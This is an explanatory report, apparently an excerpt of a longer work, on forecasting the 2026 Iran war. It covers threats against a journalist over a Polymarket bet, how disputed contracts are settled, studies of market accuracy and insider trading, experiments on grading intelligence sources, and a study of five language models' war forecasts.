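### A reporter under pressure to change a missile strike

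On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a missile exploded in a forested area outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported the impact in a short blog post. Polymarket was running a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Its rules excluded intercepted missiles, even if the debris landed in Israel and caused damage. If nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, No would win. The outcome therefore depended on whether a warhead or only debris had hit the forest.

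Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, reports that the first emails politely asked for a correction. Then someone circulated a fabricated screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree that the army had confirmed an interception. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. On 15 March a man calling himself Haim wrote that if the bettors lost $900,000, they would spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian, and mentioned details about Fabian's family. Fabian considered giving in because the disputed detail seemed trivial, but went to the police and left the report unchanged.

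Accounts of the money involved vary widely. A Washington Post analysis, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), found about $200,000 at stake at the end of 10 March and another $7 million in bets over the following days. Fabian gives more than $14 million, and Parameter's *Israeli reporter receives death threats over 17m Polymarket Iran strike bet* (2026) gives more than $17 million. The figures come from different days, and trading volume can far exceed the money at risk because it counts the same share each time somebody resells it. Only the Post's analysis separates the bets by date, and it places nearly all of the money after 10 March.

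Fabian says the army told him it was a warhead, and the video showed a blast far larger than a fragment would normally cause. But the army's daily report did not mention a strike, which started the dispute, and on 16 March a spokesperson had nothing to add. *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, states that the army later confirmed there had been no interception. That report is second-hand, but it fits the video.

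The army's failure to mention an impact should hardly have changed a forecaster's estimate. If a forecaster was 95% sure of a warhead after seeing the video, and the army would leave a harmless impact out of its daily report 60% of the time, the omission lowers the estimate only to about 92%. The messages claiming an interception deserved almost no weight, because people with money on No would have sent them whether or not there had been one. If Fabian had changed his report under threat, the change would have looked like a routine correction, and other outlets might have repeated it.

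Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts involved, and promised to pass their details to the authorities. It did not tell The Times of Israel whether it could prevent such pressure or knew of earlier cases.

### When token holders decide

The Beit Shemesh contract was still trading almost a week after the explosion. Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026) shows Yes at 99.75% while the dispute was pending. By then, as The Philadelphia Inquirer explains, latecomers were betting on how UMA's voters would rule.

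The voters who settle disputed Polymarket contracts have voting power in proportion to the tokens they commit. Those in the minority lose some of their tokens to the majority, so a voter does best by guessing what others will choose. The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* cites a Bloomberg finding that over 60% of active voters also have Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, at least one voter had money on the contract.

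In June 2026, voters had to settle a Polymarket bet on whether the United States and Iran had made a permanent peace by 15 June. A memorandum declared a permanent end to military operations but gave the two countries 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, and the official signing took place on 17 June. The voters chose Yes. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reports an analysis, by a bettor who had lost about $2,300, that found seven holders controlled 50.3% of the votes. The losers had a reasonable case on the wording, and a forecaster who correctly expected no lasting peace that month could still have lost the bet.

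Nobody seems to have counted how often settlements contradict the facts. The nearest figure comes from *Whether Is Not When*, which dated 208 geopolitical events from 2022 to 2026 by the first public report that met a contract's rules. Those dates reproduced Polymarket's own results for 98% of the related contracts. But the paper left out contracts that depended on maps or official statements, as well as events whose dates conflicted with the market. That excludes cases like Myrnohrad, so the 2% mismatch rate is probably too low for disputed war reports.

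### How accurate the prices have been

Most earlier research on geopolitical markets came from tournaments run for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, in which traders had no money at stake. In one tournament with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, the market was more accurate than a simple average of people's stated probabilities, but less accurate than an average weighted by forecasters' records and refined in other ways.

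Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, tested a real-money market in three rounds during 2023 and 2024. About 300 people took part in each round, and each received €10 to trade. Over 55 events, the Brier score mostly stayed between 0.04 and 0.06. It was low partly because most of the events were unlikely, and anyone who gives unlikely events a low probability will score well. On average, the traders overestimated the chance that events would happen by about 10%.

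On questions that also appeared on the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, the market scored 0.046 and the sites 0.073. Recalculating the scores from the 24 pairs of forecasts that Strijbis and colleagues list shows that this advantage comes from elections:

| Questions | Number | Market | Forecasting sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 10 | 0.088 | 0.158 |
| Wars, ceasefires, unrest, leaders' exits and the like | 13 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

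The table omits the remaining question, on the US debt ceiling, because the study reports its outcome inconsistently. None of the 13 events in the second row happened, so a forecaster who said 0% every time would have scored perfectly. The study therefore provides little evidence of how such a market performs when a war does break out.

Polymarket advertises 90.4% accuracy one month before settlement, but 74% of its Yes/No contracts resolve No, so always predicting No would be right 74% of the time. *Whether Is Not When* therefore looks only at events that happened. One day before the first report, prices were at 50% or more for 109 of the 193 events that had a contract trading (56%). The share was 100% for 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. The median price was 97% for talks and meetings but 32% for both military strikes and ceasefires.

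A median price of 32% is consistent with well-calibrated traders. About a third of the contracts they price at 32% would pay out, and a sample of events that happened contains only that third. Still, the median shows that a low price the day before is no reason to rule out a strike.

The deadline matters as much as the event. For the 72 events with several deadlines still trading, the median price one day ahead was 43% for the nearest deadline and 72% for the farthest. Many traders expected the event, but not by the nearest deadline. The researchers found that only about an eighth of the information in prices was about timing.

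A larger study, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), covers 353 million trades, mainly on the American exchange Kalshi, and finds that prices on political contracts are too close to 50%. Political contracts priced at 80%, for example, have paid out more than 80% of the time. This pattern may not hold for contracts on wars, because US law bars Kalshi from listing them.

### Dispersed knowledge and inside knowledge

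The case for trusting prices is that anyone who knows better than the market can profit by correcting it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rise of Geopolitical Prediction Markets* gives the example of June 2025, when many Middle East experts doubted that the United States would strike Iran but traders gave it a 58% chance by the end of the week. It also warns that few people trade most geopolitical contracts, so their prices need a wide margin of error.

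Some of the information behind that 58% may have been secret. Eight accounts won $1.8 million on long-odds bets they placed in the hours before the strike, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). The group examined every settled Polymarket contract up to March 2026 for purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour at 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time overall but 52% of the time in military markets. At those prices, they should have won at most about 35% of the time.

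The 52% does not measure insider trading, because one surprise attack settles many contracts at once, and some of the bets may have followed the first reports of an attack. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) has a similar limit. It flagged suspicious bets that made $143 million in unusual profits and won 69.9% of the time, but profitability was one of the signals used to flag them.

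Criminal cases are firmer evidence that insiders trade. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that American prosecutors charged an army sergeant in April 2026 with making about $409,881 by using classified information about the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Israeli prosecutors have indicted a reservist and a civilian over bets placed before the June 2025 war, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reports the arrest of another air force officer.

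Some defenders of these markets tolerate insiders because their trades should make prices more accurate, but in practice the benefit comes late. In *Whether Is Not When*, the share of events priced at 50% or more rose from 56% a day ahead to 64% six hours ahead and 78% in the last minute. Tracking what new, large or previously successful accounts were buying did not improve forecasts for the next three days.

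The incentive to tamper with a source is strongest when an event looks least likely. At a third of a cent per share, $1,000 would buy shares that pay out about $300,000, if enough people were selling, and the buyer needs only a changed map or a reworded article to collect. Bettors on a near-certain outcome have a similar motive to attack a report that threatens their bets.

### What a price adds to an unverified claim

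When a post about a strike appears and the price jumps from 10% to 40%, the traders have probably read the same post. The jump reflects how they weigh the claim, so a forecaster who has already weighed it should not count the jump as independent corroboration. A rise before the claim became public is somewhat better evidence, because someone may have known about the strike, but a large bet by one overconfident trader can look the same.

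Most unverified claims have no betting contract. Traders can bet on whether a strike will happen by Friday, but rarely on whether a clip is genuine or who fired a missile. Even a contract that seems to match the claim may have a different deadline or, as at Beit Shemesh, a clause that excludes the most probable version of the event.

Where a contract fits, the forecaster can work back from the price to the event. If the source would report a real event in time with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*, then

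probability of the event = (price − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.05, a price of 30% implies a 33% chance that the event will happen, so the correction is small. A price of 6% implies a chance of only about 1%, because most of that price reflects the risk of a false report.

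## How people grade sources and revise forecasts: the experiments

A forecaster who applies Bayes' rule to an unverified claim has to judge how reliable its source is. Intelligence officers routinely record that judgement on a standard scale, and since the 1960s researchers have tested how consistently they do it. Other experiments measure how people respond when several reports come from one source, and forecasting tournaments show how people revise their estimates as news arrives.

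### The Admiralty code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the scale during the Second World War, and NATO forces still use it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. A probably true report from a fairly reliable source is rated C2. NATO doctrine requires officers to choose the letter and the number independently.

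Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course what the grades meant to them. For each grade, the captains imagined a report with that grade saying the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and gave the probability that the attack would come. The table shows their average answers for all grades except F and 6, which mean that the officer cannot judge.

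| Source | Probability | Content | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 86% | 1, confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B, usually reliable | 73% | 2, probably true | 79% |
| C, fairly reliable | 57% | 3, possibly true | 61% |
| D, not usually reliable | 36% | 4, doubtfully true | 38% |
| E, unreliable | 18% | 5, improbable | 21% |

Individual captains disagreed widely, although the averages look sensible. One captain gave a report from a "fairly reliable" (C) source a 40% chance of being true, and another gave it 80%. One thought a report from a "not usually reliable" source had a 70% chance of being true. In the earlier example, retaliation has a 50% chance after a real strike and a 3% chance otherwise, so a reader who takes C to mean 40% would forecast retaliation at 22%, and one who takes it to mean 80% would forecast 41%.

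The captains agreed much more closely on the order of the grades. When Samet ranked the 25 combinations (A1 to E5) by each captain's probabilities, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89. Ordinary users may vary more than these captains did, because Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions for giving incoherent answers.

### Whether officers keep the two scales apart

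Samet also told the captains that a computer fault had deleted one half of a grade and asked them to guess the missing half from the other. An officer who thinks the scales are independent should consider every number equally likely whatever the letter. Only 10 of the 37 answered that way. The rest expected an A to come with a 1, a B with a 2 and so on.

Samet describes an Army field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had matching letters and numbers, and 74% had the same grade, B2, so the grades did little to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

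The captains gave more weight to the number. They had to choose between conflicting reports in 100 pairs, with grades such as A3 and C1, where one report said camp X would be attacked and the other said camp Y. They chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second, two weeks later. On average, two steps down the letter scale lowered a report's probability about as much as one step down the number scale.

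Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw grades with no report attached and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. This time the letter and the number affected the ratings almost equally. The analysts thought an E1 slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5 (a standardised difference of 0.27), but they did not distinguish A3 from C1 or C5 from E3. They clearly favoured the better source only when judging trustworthiness. The public answered in much the same way, so the analysts' training seems to have made little difference.

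Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's captains relied more on the number because they had a plausible report in front of them. If so, the weight people give a source depends on how they encounter the claim, which is awkward for a scale meant to be universal.

People are also inconsistent with themselves. Kelly and colleagues report that when Samet's captains chose between two grades, the probabilities they gave those grades were tied or contradicted the choice in about a third of cases. In 2023 Mandel, Irwin and colleagues found that analysts' answers changed more between two sittings when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5, than when they matched, as in A1. Kelly and colleagues showed that this result depended on a scoring formula that gives smaller errors to answers near 0% or 100%, where answers for matching grades tend to fall. With a formula that slightly penalises extreme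 answers, partly conflicting grades such as A3 produced the most consistent answers. The fairest comparison is between grades whose average answers lie near the middle of the scale. Among these, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the gap between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades probably make people less consistent, but the evidence is limited.

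### Why a grade is not a likelihood ratio

A forecaster who uses the Admiralty code can still count the same doubt twice, the error Zlotnick warned against. Under the Army manual that Samet tested, the code's number was the probability that the reported fact was true given all other available information. That probability already includes the prior, so a forecaster who sees a 4 on a surprising claim and then also applies a low base rate discounts the claim twice.

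The letter is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it reflects how often the source's past reports were true. But that record depends on what the source reported on. If a source has been right 80% of the time on matters where the prior was 50%, its reports have a likelihood ratio of 4. If it now reports a strike with a prior probability of 5%, the probability rises only to 17%. Someone who read "usually reliable" as an 80% chance that the report is true would overestimate the probability by 63 percentage points.

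Samet suggested keeping separate reliability records for different kinds of information from the same source. That would suit open-source intelligence well. The people who tracked American tankers in June 2025 were excellent at identifying aircraft, but their record on flights was a poor guide to whether they could predict when a bombing raid would begin.

The letter E could also describe either a careless source or one that lies on purpose. A careless source's reports are weak evidence, while a deliberate liar's may be good evidence that the opposite is true. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, offers a formal procedure for grading messages. Kelly and colleagues describe a related proposal by Icard for a grid of nine categories, in which sources are honest, imprecise or dishonest and content is true, indeterminate or false. A grid like that would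 have suited the Pentagon's decoy, though few forecasters would have known that night which category to use. Kelly and colleagues mention the grid as an alternative to test against the Admiralty code, not as one that experiments have shown to work better.

In a crisis, many claims come from accounts that nobody has graded before. The code rates these claims F6, which Samet considered an easy way out of a difficult evaluation. The forecaster still has to estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the best available substitute for the account's own record is how often similar accounts have been right in similar situations.

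### Several reports from one source

People can usually see that copies of one report add nothing when someone points it out, but they often fail to apply this.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. One group saw independent signals. Another group saw the first signal and its average with each of the others. If the four original signals were 40, 80, 80 and 80, which average 70, the second group would see 40, 60, 60 and 60. They could work out the original signals from these numbers, but simply averaging what they see gives 55, because the first signal now has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Many participants made this kind of mistake. Drawing their attention to the overlap had a large effect on their answers, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

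In Yousif, Aboody and Keil's *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), participants read several articles making the same claim. They were about as confident in the claim when the articles all drew on a single primary source as when they drew on separate ones, even when they had just said that separate sources were more believable.

Later work makes people look less careless. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, found the same effect when it was unclear whether the primary sources were independent. When the experimenters made the independence obvious, participants gave more weight to the claims with separate sources. Wartime reports that quote unnamed officials, like the stories about bombers going to Guam, usually don't make clear whether their sources are independent.

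A forecaster can include that doubt in the calculation. Take the earlier strike report, which would appear with probability 0.8 after a real strike and 0.1 without one, and which raised the probability from 5% to 30%. Then a second outlet reports the strike. If its source is independent, the ratio is 8 again and the probability rises to 77%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that both outlets have the same source, in which case the second would publish the story whether or not it was true. The ratio for the second report is then

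(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9 / 0.55 ≈ 1.6

and the probability rises only to about 41%. Even a moderate suspicion of a shared source removes most of the value of the second report. Treating three copies of the false Karachi port story as independent would have raised its probability to about 46%, instead of 8%.

### How tournament forecasters revised their estimates

The laboratory studies test single judgements, usually on artificial material. The best evidence on how people revise real forecasts comes from an IARPA tournament. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. These forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which did so well that IARPA stopped funding the four rival teams after the second year.

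The forecasters' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, mostly because of their most confident forecasts. Both confidence and accuracy rose as more information came in. In a 1965 study, by contrast, psychologists grew more confident in their diagnoses as they read more about a patient but did not become more accurate.

Moore and colleagues randomly varied whether forecasters received training and whether they worked in online teams. The training took about an hour and covered base rates, averaging several opinions, statistical models and common biases. It halved overconfidence over the following year, and training and teams together reduced it to 1%. This is a large effect for an hour of training, but the forecasters were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and the project paid only those who stayed for the whole year and made at least 25 forecasts.

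In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied how forecasters in the same project revised their estimates. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the less accurate ones tended either to confirm their first estimate or to revise it rarely and by a lot. However, the frequent updaters owed their advantage largely to better first estimates. Someone who starts near the right answer has little need for large revisions, so making small updates from a worse first estimate would not produce the same accuracy.

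### When one report justifies a large move

The size of a justified revision depends on the evidence, so the tournament results do not mean that a forecaster should never move by 25 points in an hour. Tournament questions mostly ran for weeks or months, and news arrived gradually. On most days a small revision or none was correct. The finding describes the habits of good forecasters across hundreds of questions and does not cover the few hours after an alert that missiles have hit a NATO country.

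The strike example shows what happens if a forecaster refuses to move. Of 135 reports, 40 were true and 95 false. Three ways of responding to them give these Brier scores on the question of whether a strike has happened:

| Response to each report | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Stay at 5% | 0.27 |
| Move to 30% | 0.21 |
| Move to 90% | 0.57 |

Moving to 30% is best, but in 95 of the 135 cases (70%) the forecaster will have to reverse the move, often within a day. Anyone who reviewed those cases one at a time would think the forecaster kept falling for false reports.

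Tournament data are little help in studying such moves, because the moves barely affect a long question's score. If a question runs for 30 days and the forecaster spends one of them at 30% instead of 5%, the average score after a false alarm rises by only about 0.003. A forecaster who checked the news once a week might miss both the report and its correction and still score almost as well. Checking weekly is fine for a tournament, but of little use to someone who has to advise a government on the day of the report.

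Forecasters can still check whether they overreact. If the starting estimate *p* is sound, Bayes' rule implies that the squared changes in a forecast, from the start to the outcome, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average over many questions. For questions that start at 5%, that is about 0.05. If a forecast rises from 5% to 30%, returns to 5% and finally falls to zero, its squared changes add up to 0.13. One such question is no cause for concern, but if it is typical of the questions that start at 5%, the forecaster is giving too much weight to unverified reports.

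### False precision and hidden disagreement

Many analysts object to numbers because a figure such as 57% suggests a measurement that nobody made. The objection has some merit, since the captains' interpretations of a grade differed by more than 20 points. Samet also expected "formidable problems" in getting officers to assign probabilities that matched the share of reports that turned out true.

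The Bayesians reply that words only hide such disagreement, and there is a well-documented example. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay by the CIA's Sherman Kent, describes a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

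A vague phrase can mislead a reader more than an overly precise number. If an analyst writes 57% but cannot distinguish it from 50% or 65%, a reader who takes the figure literally is wrong by at most eight points, which adds at most about 0.006 to the expected Brier score. If the analyst writes "fairly reliable" to mean 40% and the reader understands 80%, the mistake adds 0.16, about 25 times as much.

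Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the objection on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. They rounded the numbers into bands that corresponded to common verbal expressions, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts. Accuracy consistently fell, which would not have happened if the extra detail were meaningless. This shows that detail is useful in forecasts of events, but the same may not be true of grades for sources, because nobody in the study graded sources.

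Nobody can check whether reports graded "possibly true" were true as often as they should have been, because the label has no stated frequency. Samet proposed replacing the two scales with a single probability that the report is true, while keeping a record of each source's reliability for use when nothing else is known. Of the 37 captains, 21 supported a single scale. Asked what form it should take, 18 wanted words and numbers together, 11 numbers only and 8 words only. Using both seems best, provided that the words are defined by the numbers. A range is better than a single number when the analyst's own estimate moves by ten percentage points between morning and afternoon.

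### Grading claims with an AI assistant

There is still no direct evidence on whether AI helps analysts grade wartime claims. The closest studies test either AI models alone or people making forecasts.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) belongs to the first kind. It compares language models' ratings of 2,302 news outlets with those of two rating organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check. This tests only the letter half of the Admiralty code, which grades the source and not the claim. A reliable outlet can still carry a false claim, as the AP did over Przewodów. The organisations' ratings are also partly public, so a model that agrees with them may be reproducing ratings from its training data.

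Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. Some people got an assistant that gave careful forecasting advice, some got one designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group got a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions. The first two groups were each roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group. The flawed assistant helped about as much as the careful one in the main analysis, but the careful one did better once the researchers excluded one unusual question. Part of the benefit may have come from thinking the question through with any capable assistant.

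Neither study asked people to judge a rumour before it had been confirmed or debunked. A useful experiment would have analysts grade a mix of true and false claims from a real crisis, with and without an assistant, using only the information available in the first hours. It would also need to record which claims both the analyst and the assistant got wrong, because an analyst who agrees after reading the assistant's verdict has not given an independent opinion.

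## Human and AI forecasts of the 2026 Iran war

Forecasters, bettors and language models all made numerical forecasts about the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. They seldom answered the same question on the same day, so their forecasts are better evidence of which reports influenced them than of who was most accurate.

### The odds of an American strike

The fullest series of forecasts comes from Sentinel, a forecasting team that scans news and social media for signs of global catastrophe. Sentinel (2026) estimated the chance of a strike before April in most of its weekly issues before the war. The table also includes Polymarket prices, which an anonymous tracking site recorded in *Seven Escalation Tracks Converging* (2026) and *US Strikes Iran By...?* (2026).

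| Date in 2026 | Forecast by | Strike before April | Main news on Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Sentinel | 34% | Iran halts planned executions of protesters after American threats |
| 26 January | Sentinel | 66% | American warships head for the region |
| 2 February | Sentinel | 52% | Trump says talks are under way |
| 16 February | Sentinel | 48% | A second aircraft carrier sets out; nuclear talks are to continue |
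| 22 February | Polymarket | 57% | The build-up continues |
| 23 February | Sentinel | 66% | The build-up continues |
| 25 February | Polymarket | 61% | Iran says a deal is within reach |

The issue of 16 February gave 69% for a strike before April and 48% for one before July. The July figure can't be lower, because any strike before April is also before July. The team probably swapped the two numbers, so the table lists 48% for April and 69% for July.

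The estimate moved most in the week the warships set out, rising from 34% to 66%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. That is high for a deployment, which may only be a threat, but the United States had attacked Iran after a similar build-up seven months earlier. The estimate then fell to 52%, partly because a week had passed and partly, it seems, because Trump said that talks were continuing. That statement deserved little weight, since Trump had also spoken of negotiations two days before the bombing of June 2025.

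These large swings are not a sign of overreaction. If 34% was a sound starting point, the squared changes in the forecast should add up to about 0.22 on average (0.34 × 0.66). Sentinel's squared changes, including the last one from 66% to certainty, add up to 0.27.

The crowd on Good Judgment Open was less confident than Sentinel. On 21 February it gave a 75% chance of a strike before 26 December, up from about 62% a month earlier. Two days later Sentinel gave a 79% chance of a strike by the end of June. Sentinel's deadline was almost six months earlier, so the two groups disagreed by more than four points.

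Sentinel and Polymarket both considered a strike by the end of February unlikely. On 23 February Sentinel gave 38% for a strike by 8 March. The Polymarket price for a strike by 28 February fell from 20% on the 22nd to 10% on the 25th. The tracking site attributed the fall to hopes for the nuclear talks in Geneva, but traders who expected a deal would also have sold the contract for the end of March, and its price rose. The passing of three of the six remaining days would have halved the February price by itself if each day carried the same risk. Copying the prices of 25 February would have scored 0.81 on the 28 February deadline and 0.15 on the end-of-March deadline.

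On Metaculus, a third forecasting site, 402 people answered *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026?*, which resolved yes. The site lists 11 factors that forecasters considered, eight of which pointed towards an attack. Those eight included a Guardian report of 26 February that the Geneva talks had ended without a deal, and an Al Jazeera comparison of the military build-up with the one before June 2025. The three that pointed against an attack were regional powers' objections to the use of their airspace, Iran's statement that it was ready for a peace process, and new American sanctions on Iranian oil. Two of the eight factors concerned the same build-up, so a forecaster who simply counted factors would have counted it twice.

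Little of this evidence was in doubt. Anyone could confirm that the carriers had sailed and the talks had ended, so the uncertainty was mostly about what Trump would decide.

### Ground troops, shipping and the ceasefire

Unnamed sources mattered more once the war had begun. On 9 March Sentinel gave a 21% chance that the United States would place at least 1,000 troops in Iran before May. By 30 March the estimate was 66%, with a deadline two months later. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, lists the evidence behind the later estimate. About 2,200 Marines had reached the region, and the Washington Post had reported that the Pentagon was preparing for weeks of ground operations. An official from an unnamed mediating country said that Trump was leaning towards an invasion, and Trump told the Financial Times he was interested in seizing Kharg Island, Iran's oil terminal.

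A week later the estimate for the same deadline was 39%. Aides had said Trump would accept ending the war without reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Gulf's oil, and Trump had said the war could end in two to three weeks. The drop implies a likelihood ratio of about one third, and it was based almost entirely on statements, since the Marines were still in the region. People around a negotiation have reasons to talk up an invasion one week and a withdrawal the next, whatever the president intends. A ratio nearer one half would have left the estimate at about 49%.

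The same posts show how quickly battlefield claims can be scaled back. After Iran shot down an American F-15E, early reports described a firefight and put hundreds of American personnel on Iranian soil to rescue the crew. Later reports put the number below 100, and both American and Iranian sources denied the firefight. Iran had reason to claim a battle, so its denial was better evidence than the American one. When pictures seemed to show an American radar plane completely destroyed at a Saudi base, Sempere wrote that the attack had "destroyed or damaged" it, because it was certain that the plane had been hit but not that it had been destroyed.

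Sempere also tried to estimate the odds of escalation from the oil price. Assuming Brent crude would rise to $150 a barrel in an escalation and fall to $80 if the war ended, a price of $110 implied a 43% chance of escalation. Sempere called this a simplification. With $200 instead of $150, as some analysts were warning, the estimate falls to 25%.

On 7 April the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire through Pakistan, which resolved Metaculus' question *Will the US and Iran agree to a ceasefire before May 2026?* as yes. Of the 13 factors that its 490 forecasters listed, seven pointed against a ceasefire, including Israel's aim of regime change and a judgement that the current chance was near zero. Five pointed towards one, including a Semafor story of 14 March, in which American officials said that Israel was running critically low on interceptors, and a RUSI analysis of how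 fast both sides were using up munitions. The Semafor story relied on an anonymous briefing, but the RUSI analysis gave it some support, because the rate of fire would be expected to cause a shortage.

The day before the ceasefire, Sentinel's forecasters gave only a 20% chance that the United States and Israel would end hostilities by 21 April. The forecast was about an end to hostilities rather than a ceasefire, so it was not as bad a miss as it looks. American ships began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April and had seized an Iranian cargo ship by the 20th. Around the end of June, Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) reported another round of fighting and another truce.

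The team's shipping forecasts were more clearly wrong. On 9 March it gave a 39% chance that traffic through the strait would return to 75% of its pre-war level before April, and a 61% chance that it would do so before May. Traffic had not recovered by the end of March, and on 20 April the strait was still largely closed. In mid-April the forecasters gave a 38% chance of a return to 60% of normal by 1 June, and around the end of June they gave a 43% chance of a return to half of normal by mid-July.

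By contrast, their estimate of the chance that Iran's regime would fall in 2026 dropped from 45% just after the death of Ali Khamenei to 25% four weeks later, with the Revolutionary Guards still in control.

### Five models and 42 questions

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave five language models the news available at each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and asked them what would happen next. The moments run from the eve of the strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours, and include an attack on an oil tanker, Qatar's halt to gas production and the choice of a new supreme leader. The researchers chose the moments from news coverage and informal interviews with five people in the Middle East.

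Each moment came with three to five questions whose answers would later be known (42 in all) and five open-ended ones. Each model answered every question once, in a separate conversation, and ended each answer with a probability. Two researchers read all the answers and extracted the numbers by hand. An event counted if it had happened by the time of writing, so every question had at least a week to resolve.

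The models, whose training had ended before the war, scored as follows. The first column is the study's own measure, one minus the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. The second column is the Brier score, calculated here by averaging the squared gaps in the study's question-by-question results.

| Model | Study's score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
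|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

All five did much better than someone who always said 50%, who would get 0.50 in the first column and 0.25 in the second. The study's calibration score rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.58, and one who says 100% can expect 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the results. GPT-5.4's cautious numbers lower its score on this measure, but it also comes last on the Brier score, which does not reward exaggeration. The differences among the other four are too small to mean anything.

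The average score was 0.79 on energy and markets, 0.74 on the outbreak of war, and 0.67 on both the widening of the war and political signals. The models did best at tracing consequences, such as how a halt in Qatari gas supply would affect prices, and worse at predicting government decisions.

The five did worst on whether Iran would abandon its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They gave this a probability of 66% to 95%, but it had not happened by the cutoff. The 66% came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had argued that a formal withdrawal was unlikely, so it may have been counting lesser steps. Many of the questions are similarly ambiguous. The answer to "Could nuclear weapons be used as part of the conflict?" is yes even if nobody uses one, but the study scored it as a forecast that somebody would.

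In open-ended answers on 6 March, Kimi and Qwen expected the fighting to ease in four to eight weeks, and GPT-5.4 in two to four. The ceasefire came four and a half weeks later. No model expected a world war at any of the 11 moments.

### Reports of progress in Geneva

On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the news that the models read contained both an enormous military build-up and reports from Omani mediators of "significant progress" in Geneva. One question asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran, and another whether it could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. The scores and the known outcomes imply these probabilities:

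| Model | Strikes on Iran | Sanctions or diplomacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini took the progress as a sign that the build-up was meant to gain leverage. Claude argued that such a large force had created its own momentum, and that Trump could no longer withdraw it without losing credibility.

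The two outcomes are nearly mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 126% for Claude and Kimi, 135% for GPT-5.4 and 140% for the other two. Neither question had a deadline, which allows some overlap, since a government can negotiate first and attack later. The models also could not see their own answers to the other question. A forecaster who uses a chatbot can check for this by asking about both outcomes in the same conversation and requiring the numbers to add up.

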